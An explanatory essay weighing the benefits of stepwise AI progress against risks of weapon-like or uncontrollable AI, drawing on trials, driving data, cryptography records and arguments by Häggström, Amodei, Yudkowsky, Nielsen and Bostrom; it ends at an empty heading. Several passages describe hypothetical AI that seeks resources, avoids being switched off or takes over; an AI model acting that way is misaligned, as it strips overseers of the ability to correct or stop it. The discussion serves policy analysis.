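# Do the benefits of step-by-step AI progress justify its risks if the path ends in a weapon or an uncontrollable system?

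## The dilemma and the terms it uses

Companies improve artificial intelligence (AI) in steps. A step is an increase in capability that a company develops or releases, such as a new frontier model (a model at the limit of what AI can do at the time). These steps bring benefits in medicine, science, software and everyday work. But many researchers and some company leaders think further steps could lead to AI that works as a weapon of mass destruction or that nobody can control. A central dispute in AI ethics and governance is whether the benefits justify continuing.

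The dilemma arises whenever a developer must decide whether to release a new model. Suppose the model would help millions of people understand a diagnosis, run a small business or finish a degree, but would also slightly raise the chance of an irreversible disaster, by an amount nobody can measure well.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) applies this question to OpenAI's then-pending decision on whether to release GPT-5. He compares Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, to a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a drawbridge that has begun to lift, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. No sensible passenger would agree. Häggström concludes that Altman had even more reason for restraint than the driver. He grants that GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but argues that the risk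 falls on eight billion people instead of four, and that nobody has a reliable estimate of it for a new AI model, whereas the passengers know their odds.

OpenAI released GPT-5 and no such disaster followed. This is weak evidence that the release was safe, because a release with a 1% chance of disaster would also go well 99 times in 100.

### The stepwise argument and the endpoint argument

The case for releasing the model, and then the next one, is the stepwise argument:

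1. The benefits of each step exceed the risk of that step.
2. If every step in a series is justified, the series is justified.
3. So developers should continue.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* comes close to this. The company once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, to arrive in a single jump. It was therefore very cautious with weak systems, and at first held back its GPT-2 model for fear of malicious use. It now regards the first general intelligence as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and it prefers "incremental steps" to reasoning backward from "hypothetical end states". On this view, developers learn from each release how to make the next system safe, and society gets time to adapt. If that is right, the lessons count among the benefits in the first premise, and holding a model back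 carries a safety risk of its own.

In February, Anthropic (2026), a rival developer, announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. The policy requires the company to routinely publish Risk Reports explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks of training or deploying them. A series of favourable reports would match the first premise of the stepwise argument, with the developer itself making the judgements.

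The opposing case starts from the endpoint, the kind of system to which continued steps are supposed to lead. It comes in two forms. A weapon-like system gives whoever directs it the power to cause mass harm or to overpower everyone else. An uncontrollable system is one that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off. The endpoint argument then runs:

1. Continued steps lead to a weapon-like system or an uncontrollable system.
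2. That outcome would be worse than the benefits of the steps are good.
3. People may be unable to stop before they reach it.
4. So developers should not continue.

Writers differ in how strongly they claim that the steps lead to disaster. Linch makes a modest version of the claim in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, and only for loss of control. Linch argues that the largest technology companies are building systems that will beat humans at almost every task of economic or military value, and that many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world. Nobody can specify those goals or verify what the systems will do. Linch concludes only that this can end very badly. Häggström's version is similar. He holds that machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to seize power are possible and may come soon, and that without successful alignment they may put other goals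 ahead of human welfare. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

The strong version is a forecast that the path will end badly. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that rushing ahead means killing everyone. If that is true, there is little benefit left to weigh, because the people a superintelligence might have cured would die with everyone else. Someone who holds only that the path could end badly must also show that the chance is large enough, or the loss great enough, to outweigh benefits that are fairly certain.

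Yudkowsky and his co-author, Nate Soares, take the benefits of AI seriously and would call it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They reject the choice between "now or never", and they want medical research to go on in the meantime, with the help of narrow AI built for that purpose. They want people to avoid anything that brings superintelligence "even incrementally closer". So the endpoint argument is against steps toward superintelligence and not necessarily against every kind of AI, though a general-purpose model that helps with medical research may well be such a step.

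In this debate, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The word has recently acquired a second use. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that an order of September 29 makes "Super Intelligence" the US government's preferred name for AI in general. A few days earlier, Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, had pointed out that the phrase was already a term of art. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* (2026) gives the usual meaning as a hypothetical system that surpasses humans across a very broad range of fields. The official name also covers AI that has existed for decades, but the endpoint argument concerns the hypothetical kind.

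### How both can look sound

The two conclusions contradict each other, so at least one premise or inference must be wrong. The contradiction is easy to miss because the evidence for the stepwise argument comes mostly from steps that companies have already taken, whose benefits people can count, while the endpoint argument is about steps that nobody has taken yet.

A path of AI progress could have ten steps, where the first nine do a great deal of good and no harm, and the tenth produces an uncontrollable system. Someone at the ninth step would see only successes. The premise that each step's benefits exceed its risk would be false because it fails at the tenth step, but nothing in the record so far would show that.

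The same example shows how much the endpoint argument depends on its premise about stopping. If people could see the tenth step coming and refuse it, they could have all the benefits of the first nine without the harm of the tenth, and the sensible advice would be to continue and stop at nine. The bad ending is a reason not to continue only if people might not recognise the last safe step, or might recognise it and go on anyway.

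OpenAI accepts, at least on paper, that there is a point at which to stop. In an older statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it allowed that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift. It goes further in *AI progress and recommendations*, where it says that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. A defender of the endpoint argument can agree with both statements and still doubt that a company would know when it had reached the stopping point. A rule about deployment also does not cover training and internal use, which come before deployment.

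The stepwise argument also has an internal problem, because the phrase "the risk of that step" is ambiguous. It might mean only the harm that this particular model could do. The first premise is then believable for many releases, but the inference to the whole series fails because it leaves out how each step helps make the next one possible. A new model can raise revenue, attract investment and help write its successor's code. The phrase might instead include a step's contribution to everything that comes after. The inference is then much safer, but nobody can establish the first premise without first judging where the path leads, which is the question at issue. The argument looks strongest to someone who uses the narrow meaning when assessing a release and the broad meaning when adding the releases up.

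In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement about AI by using several language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, 82% of the pairs were contradictory. The disagreements arose mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Values mattered more in the debate about AI companionship.

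One of their pairs fits the two arguments closely. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive, whether the steps lead to extinction, and whether people could fix problems along the way or recover from a failure. LeCun expects gradual development, with countermeasures appearing as they did after earlier breakthroughs. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that nobody would be left to develop a countermeasure after an existential failure.

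This finding comes from guests on one podcast, who are not a representative sample of opinion, and about three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker left unstated and the software supplied. Still, it suggests that evidence could shift the debate over existential risk more than the debate's tone implies.

### Two different endpoints

The endpoint argument joins its two bad outcomes with an "or", and they are different problems.

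A weapon-like system can be fully obedient. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* recounts some of the futures that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned about, including swarms of billions of armed, autonomous drones. Suppose a ruler owns such a swarm and it attacks exactly the people the ruler wants dead. No engineer has made a mistake, and the swarm is aligned in the ordinary technical sense, because it pursues the goals its user intends. Its reliability is what makes it dangerous to everyone except the ruler.

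An uncontrollable system, by contrast, may start from a purpose that nobody would object to. Häggström mentions the standard example of an AI whose ultimate goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible, a goal that a factory manager might innocently set. A sufficiently capable system would make more paperclips if it acquired more resources and if nobody could switch it off. Häggström cites a body of theory according to which almost any ultimate goal gives a capable AI reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The example illustrates how a harmless aim and great capability could together produce something people cannot stop, but it doesn't establish whether real systems will behave this way.

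OpenAI draws a similar line between human misuse and misaligned AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* draws the contrast most starkly, between takeover by misaligned AI and takeover by whoever controls superintelligence. Those in control could be AI companies. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei ranks these companies just after authoritarian governments as a source of risk, because they own the data centres, know best how to use the models and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

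This distinction matters for anyone who hopes to answer the endpoint argument with a technical fix. A complete solution to alignment would prevent the paperclip case, but the ruler's swarm would still work, perhaps better than before. Locking a model inside one company keeps it from outside criminals, but does little about a model that resists its developers. It also leaves the company with a great deal of power. The two dangers can occur together, as when a military system escapes its commander's control.

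Neither endpoint is automatically an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed millions would be horrific, but humanity could recover from it. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI to make revolt impossible might kill fewer people and still be existential, because it would never end. The premise that the harm outweighs the benefits is easiest to defend when the harm is existential. It is less obvious that a terrible but recoverable disaster would outweigh cures and prosperity on a very large scale.

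### Whether the risk is a roll of the dice

As stated, both arguments treat the risk of each step as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November, Amodei (2026) writes that he thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that govern it. He disagrees with people who imagine building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks people should ask how to build it as well as whether to. He applies this to both endpoints. Whether criminals can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and on how the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei believes the right choices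 can make the risks very small, though never zero.

This is a fair objection to the claim that continued steps lead to disaster however the systems are built, since they may do so under some ways of building and not others. It is also a problem for the stepwise argument, because two companies could take the same step in capability and only the one that took it carefully might be justified.

For some people, though, the risk is still like a roll of the dice. Amodei can decide how Anthropic trains its models. A member of the public is more like the passenger in Häggström's taxi, and has to guess how well several competing drivers will behave. Suppose, for illustration, that careful development carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe and careless development a 1 in 5 risk. Someone who thinks either kind of development is equally likely would put the overall risk at about 1 in 10, even though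 every part of it depends on human choices.

Yudkowsky uses the same image, saying that the dice for superhuman AI are "dramatically loaded against us". He does not think the odds are fixed either, since he too wants people to take the time to do the job properly. He and Amodei disagree about whether developers can learn to do that job while they continue to advance AI step by step. Amodei thinks they can, provided they slow down.

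## What each step has delivered

The stepwise argument assumes that each step's benefits exceed its risk. Researchers carefully measured several benefits of AI in 2025 and 2026, and some are large. It is harder to tell how much of this benefit came from the latest step, because some of the best results come from systems built for a single task, and few studies separate what a new model adds from what its predecessor could already do.

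### Safer driving

The clearest gain is in road safety. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared its crash record over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with a benchmark for average human drivers. Its cars were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for the benchmark. That is 82% fewer, a difference of 841 crashes over the full distance. They were also in 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, a difference of 55.

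Waymo was judging its own product, so its choice of benchmark matters. The company built the benchmark from police crash records in the areas where it operates, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the human crash rate to account for the injury crashes that are never reported to police, which federal regulators estimate at 32% of the total. The adjustment is reasonable, and even without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%.

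The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The human figures include drunk and drowsy drivers, which is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, but a careful driver would gain less by switching.

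### Medicine

The strongest medical result comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI-supported group, AI decided whether each scan needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists spot cancers. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. It also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

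Catching more cancers helps patients only if some of those cancers would otherwise have become dangerous. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors find between screening rounds, after a scan that seemed clear. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Interval cancer rates don't show how many lives screening saves, but on this measure AI-supported screening did at least as well as standard screening, within the margin the researchers had set, and with much less work.

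Drug discovery is at an earlier stage. In September Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in a phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. The company used AI to choose the drug's biological target and to design the molecule. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that in an earlier trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 mL more air after 12 weeks, while the placebo group lost 20.3 mL. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 mL. But the trial was small. The medical outlet AJMC reported that the plausible range for the placebo group ran from a loss of 116 mL to a gain of 76 mL, and that the quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive.

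Other drugs of this kind have a mixed record. Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026) reports that few have reached human trials. Those that have tend to do better than traditional drugs in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but the advantage may not last, and a candidate for the nerve disease ALS failed early. By October no AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug. An FDA decision on it is expected in mid-March, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because its discoverers used physics simulations as well as machine learning.

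General-purpose language models have so far shown less benefit to patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma do much of the work of doctors. They randomly assigned 103 of these officers to work with or without a language model that checked their records and raised alerts. Experts rated the notes and treatment plans of the officers with AI as clearly better, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, though the data were also compatible with no effect. They concluded that any benefit is probably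 modest. At four US cents per patient, a modest benefit could still be good value, and current models are stronger than those of mid-2025, when the trial ran.

Patients who consult a language model directly may gain less than its medical knowledge would suggest. In the randomised study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, people using language models identified the relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The way people and models interacted caused the difficulty, and standard tests of medical knowledge had not predicted it.

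### Gains and costs at work

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, which employs two of the six authors. Alibaba randomly gave some of its human agents an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and suggested a reply. On average, agents with the assistant finished chats sooner and received higher ratings. But customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before, so agents with the assistant weren't solving noticeably more problems.

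In the same experiment, however, using the assistant lowered ratings and increased repeat contacts among the fifth of agents who had the best ratings beforehand. These agents handle several chats at once, and the assistant seems to have disrupted their routine, because they spent longer away from each conversation and took longer to reply.

In software, the estimates have changed quickly. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks in early 2025 when they could use AI. In August 2025 it began a second experiment with newer tools. Ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new recruits took 4% less, although both uncertainty ranges included no gain. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers would not take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without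 AI.

These refusals are evidence of how much users value the tools. METR offered developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose, but a growing share would not do half of the work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had paid $150 an hour in its first study, so the lower rate probably explains part of the reluctance. People can also value a tool that does not make them faster, and METR had found earlier that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable.

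None of these experiments could show whether firms offered fewer jobs, which is the harm that matters most to people starting a career. Alibaba's experiment compared agents who already had jobs. The weaker agents gained most, which might help beginners keep up, but might equally let a firm handle the same number of chats with fewer staff. The earlier research that Ni and colleagues review is mixed. In customer support, AI has helped less experienced workers most, but other studies suggest that it may favour experienced workers where it complements what they already know. A full account would have to subtract lost wages and lost training from the gains in output.

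### What a new model adds

The benefit of the next step in AI is only what it adds to what existing systems can do, and that benefit often lasts only until the same improvement would have arrived anyway. Even a perfect measure of everything AI does for people would not show how much the next step adds. For example, a new model that reads mammograms exactly as well as the current software adds nothing to breast screening, however many cancers the software finds.

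Two experiments come close to measuring this added benefit. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali gave 300 professional translators one of 13 language models or none. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model made the translators 12.3% faster and raised their earnings per minute by 16.1%. A 2025 paper with the same main title covers consulting, data analysis and management. In that experiment, using a model released one year later cut task time by about 8%, a result that barely meets the usual threshold for statistical significance.

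An invented example shows how much the method of counting matters. A million office workers each do 1,000 tasks a year, and each task takes 60 minutes without AI. The current model reduces that to 45 minutes, and a model one year newer takes off another 8%, which leaves 41.4 minutes. The developer could truthfully announce that people who use the new model save 18.6 minutes per task, or 310 million hours a year. But the current model already saves 15 of those minutes, so the new one saves only 3.6 more, or 60 million hours a year. If an equally good model would arrive six months later anyway, releasing this one now saves an extra 30 million hours in total, about a tenth of the announced yearly figure.

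Thirty million hours is still a lot, roughly what 15,000 people work in a year. Those hours, plus whatever the model adds elsewhere, are the benefit to weigh against the risk of the step.

Past benefits don't count in this comparison because they don't depend on further steps. If every developer stopped building new models tomorrow, Waymo's cars could go on avoiding crashes and Swedish radiologists could keep using their software. A run of good steps is some reason to expect another good one, but the next step still needs its own evaluation, just as a new drug needs its own trial even when the company has a good record.

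Existing models could also provide benefits that they do not yet provide. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and judged about 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in fewer than 20% of cases, and the experts judged 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. Helping clinicians use the model they have might do more for patients than giving clinicians a better one.

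But counting this way can also undervalue a step. An average gain of 8% is a poor measure of a model that can do something no earlier model could. If nobody would ever have found a drug without AI, the benefit is the drug itself, not just getting it a few years sooner. The pace may also have changed since these experiments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about this summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. A year of progress could therefore be worth much more than it was. A defender of the next step may also count the later advances it makes possible, provided they count the risks of those advances too.

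### Whether narrow AI would be enough

If narrow AI, which does one job, can provide the most valuable benefits, people could have them without moving toward superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument about medicine, saying that ordinary research and narrow AI could advance promising approaches such as gene therapy and cancer vaccines.

The trials so far mostly support the case for narrow AI systems. The software in the Swedish screening trial is a narrow system, and the last women joined in December 2022, so the results don't depend on frontier models released since then. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the software points out something in an image. Waymo's system is built to drive cars. Insilico combined specialised tools to develop rentosertib,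 and went from a biological target to a candidate drug in about 18 months instead of the typical three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*.

Each narrow system solves only one problem. A clinical officer in Nairobi may see an infected wound, a feverish child and a patient with high blood pressure in the same morning, with few doctors to ask for help, since sub-Saharan Africa has only about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people. A general model can advise on all three cases. In drug discovery, Insilico saved time in the early part of a process that can take up to 15 years.

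The case for general systems is most persuasive in medical research. This research is slow at many stages, and a system that can read the literature, propose a mechanism, write the analysis code and plan the trial might speed up all of them. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

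The evidence for his forecast is indirect. The workplace experiments show the same kind of model helping translators, consultants and customer-service agents, which no narrow tool could do. Faster progress in AI itself is better evidence, because there general systems are speeding up research. But AI researchers can run many of their experiments on computers, whereas medical researchers eventually have to give a drug to patients and wait for the results.

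Drug trials take years and usually end in failure. According to FDA figures that AIAIAI.FYI reproduces, phase 2 trials last up to two years and phase 3 trials one to four. About 70% of drugs get through phase 1, 33% through phase 2 and 25% to 30% through phase 3. Together, these rates mean that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases. For most major diseases to have a cure by 2036, a very large number of good candidates would have to enter trials in the next few years, or AI would have to make trials much quicker or failures much rarer. A system that understood disease far better than people do might make failures rarer by choosing better drugs to test. AI-discovered drugs have a good record in phase 1, which is a small sign that this could happen, but most drugs fail in the later phases, which test whether they work.

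Yudkowsky and Soares's alternative need not be limited to narrow systems. The Kenyan clinics gave an existing general model one job, and researchers could do the same in many other fields without training anything more capable. So the benefits that count in favour of another step are those that narrow AI and existing general models could not deliver, or could deliver only much later. Some medical research probably falls into this group, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

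The answer affects how much harm a delay would do. Amodei himself now accepts some delay, because he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If his medical forecast is right, many people could die because of the delay, since a cure that would have come in 2034 might come in 2036. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about narrow AI, much of the medical progress would continue during the delay.

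## Why the same capabilities can serve as weapons

An AI system with a far better understanding of disease than people have could choose better drugs to test, but that understanding would also include how to cause disease. Knowledge or technology that serves both beneficial and harmful purposes is called dual-use. If the useful capabilities of AI are also the dangerous ones, a developer could take every step for a good reason and still end up with a weapon-like system.

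### The dilemma in biology

In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, Miller and Selgelid (2007) explain that people can sometimes use the same research for good and for harm. The researcher usually intends only good, so the dilemma comes from what others might do. For example, a terrorist might steal a pathogen, or a government might build on a published result.

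In one example, scientists trying to control plagues of mice in Australia wanted to engineer a virus that would make the mice infertile. In 2001 they reported that they had accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. Nobody on the team wanted a weapon, but the result suggested that someone might be able to make smallpox resistant to vaccines in a similar way.

Almost any knowledge could help somebody do harm, so the definition of dual use needs a threshold. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, says that scientists face a dual-use problem only when the risk of bad use is high enough to make it unclear whether it is permissible to go ahead. A school chemistry book could help a poisoner, but the risk is too low to call its publication into question.

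Separating military research from civilian research doesn't help much. As Miller and Selgelid point out, anyone preparing a defence against a biological weapon has to learn how the agent causes disease, evades the immune system and spreads, which an attacker also needs to know.

The best-known attempt to stop research of this kind is the US government's pause on some virus experiments from 2014 to 2017. In 2011, two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Scientists call this gain-of-function research because it gives a virus new properties. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018) write in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* that such experiments made the dual-use problem in biology clear. Supporters said the work would help with vaccines and show which wild viruses to watch. Critics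 feared that a modified virus would escape or that someone would copy the methods.

Accidents in the summer of 2014 strengthened the critics' case. One federal laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom. In October the government stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Francis Collins, who led the National Institutes of Health at the time, later said the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had since let 10 resume.

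In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review. Before funding a project that might create a more dangerous pandemic virus, officials had to judge that its benefits justified its risks and that no safer method would work equally well. The second condition resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for narrow AI, because a risky route to a benefit is hard to justify when a safer one exists. In May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, pending a new policy.

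The pause did not bind foreign laboratories or privately funded ones, but officials could at least specify what they were stopping. A reviewer can see from a grant application which virus a team wants to change and what property the team wants to give it, and can reject the application before work starts.

### Why AI is harder to divide

Developers of general-purpose AI can't describe their work precisely in advance, because they train one model for thousands of uses. Suppose a hospital's security engineer asks a model to look for flaws in the software that holds patient records. The model has to read the code, work out what the programmers overlooked and check that the flaw is real. A criminal who wants to hold the same records to ransom needs the same work done, but would then exploit the flaw instead of fixing it. A government that paused all research into finding flaws would therefore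 also delay their repair. Much of the ability to find flaws also comes from general programming skill, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

Code-breaking is a measurable example. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on a public number that is the product of two secret primes. Finding those primes amounts to decryption, according to Scientific American. On September 3 Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced that he had factored a 260-digit (862-bit) number, according to Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*. He used graphics chips and AI agents, according to kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. His record lasted 16 days, until Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the factors of an 896-bit number that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Weis works at Anthropic and ran the job on idle graphics chips, according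 to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

These records do not put ordinary web traffic at risk. With the best method known for conventional computers, the work needed to factor a number N grows roughly as exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)). The 896-bit number factored in September therefore took about 7 times as much work as the 829-bit record that had stood since 2020. A 2,048-bit number, a common size for protecting websites, would take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit number, so Ivezic considers 2,048-bit keys out of reach of conventional computers. But 1,024-bit keys, which some old equipment still uses, would take only about 30 times as much work as the September record. Publishing such records helps defenders see that they should retire short keys, but the same skills would help a spy decrypt archived messages protected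 by those keys.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had told the US government and saw no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards or explained whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge how serious the flaws are.

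The companies found these weaknesses while testing models they had not released. A developer can therefore acquire a capability that is obviously useful to an attacker before deciding whether to release the model, and safeguards on the public product would come too late to prevent that. The companies ran the tests partly to give defenders time to act, but testing whether a model can break a cipher requires using it to attempt the attack.

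Trying to break a cryptographic method can also increase confidence in it. Anthropic separately published results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, describes a new theoretical attack on some "structured" lattices. Against current standards, the attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. The same research found no better attack on unstructured lattices and strengthened the theory behind them, so cryptographers now know more about which method to trust.

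The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A model can answer hard questions about viruses without being able to teach the manual skill that laboratory work requires. But neither company could still assume that its models were too weak to provide significant help, and models have improved a great deal since.

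### Nielsen's argument that power is the danger

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would give, whether to people or to machines. Most discussion focuses instead on whether people could control it, which he thinks is a mistake.

Nielsen starts from the claim that a deep understanding of nature is always dual use. Quantum mechanics helped to produce semiconductors and modern molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. Nobody could have had the first two without the knowledge behind the third also coming to exist. Superintelligence would speed up discovery of every kind and greatly reduce the expertise and money needed to use the results. Nielsen worries that there may be a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill more than 90% of people.

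Some people would use such a weapon. In the 1990s, leaders of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about an apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people, far fewer than they wanted to. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have mostly lacked.

Nielsen argues that even if one developer trains its system to refuse such people, others will build systems that don't refuse, because armies, open-source developers and people who want the truth will not all accept the same limits. He also thinks it is inherently easier to build a system that seeks the truth than one that withholds the dangerous parts, because people can agree more easily on what is true than on what is too dangerous to know.

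Nielsen thinks alignment research can bring the danger closer. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI safer, but it also made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, which helped set off the race to build more powerful systems. Nielsen still considers alignment necessary, but not sufficient, like arm strength for an Olympic swimmer.

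The example shows only that alignment research can speed up AI when it makes a product more attractive, which is a narrower conclusion than Nielsen's. Some safety research slows AI down, such as a test that gives a company reason to hold a model back. Nielsen believes that companies will nearly always pay for enough alignment work, and that a person who wants to reduce the risk should therefore usually do something else. This is doubtful for superintelligence, because companies have more reason to pay for a model that is pleasant and obedient today than for proof that a much stronger one will stay under control, especially if the proof would take years.

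Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised the different objection that if one superintelligence ends up dominating the world, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether it is aligned. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and that the market supplies it well. But in Byrnes's scenario no rival system would be left for a malicious group to use, so much of Nielsen's worry about systems spreading would not apply. The remaining danger would come from the system itself or whoever directed it.

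### Whether the world is vulnerable

Nielsen's argument builds on a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are ones that do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, but they can't see into the urn or put a ball back. As in the ten-step example above, a fatal draw could follow many good ones.

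Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they first change how the world is governed. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He thinks the world is exposed because states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no one can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would welcome destruction.

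Nielsen's version is more extreme, as he acknowledges, because his recipe has to be cheap and easy. A treaty among a few governments might be enough to control a dangerous technology that only a large state could afford, but if anyone could make it in a garage, governments would have to monitor everyone. Bostrom considers very intrusive surveillance as a possible response, but a government with that much power over its citizens would also be a danger. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies or states would create the same danger by concentrating power in their hands.

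Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball. Nielsen thinks it probably does, but an acquaintance he greatly respects thinks it extremely unlikely, and neither could prove his case in their correspondence. Nielsen offers fire as a counterexample to the common feeling that enormous destruction can't be cheap. One person can start a fire for free and destroy property worth millions of dollars. Americans lost $55 billion to fire in 2014 and spent $273 billion on protection against it, or about five dollars for each dollar lost. So people can live with a cheap, destructive technology, but doing so is expensive, and they had thousands of years to learn how.

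### Where defence can keep ahead

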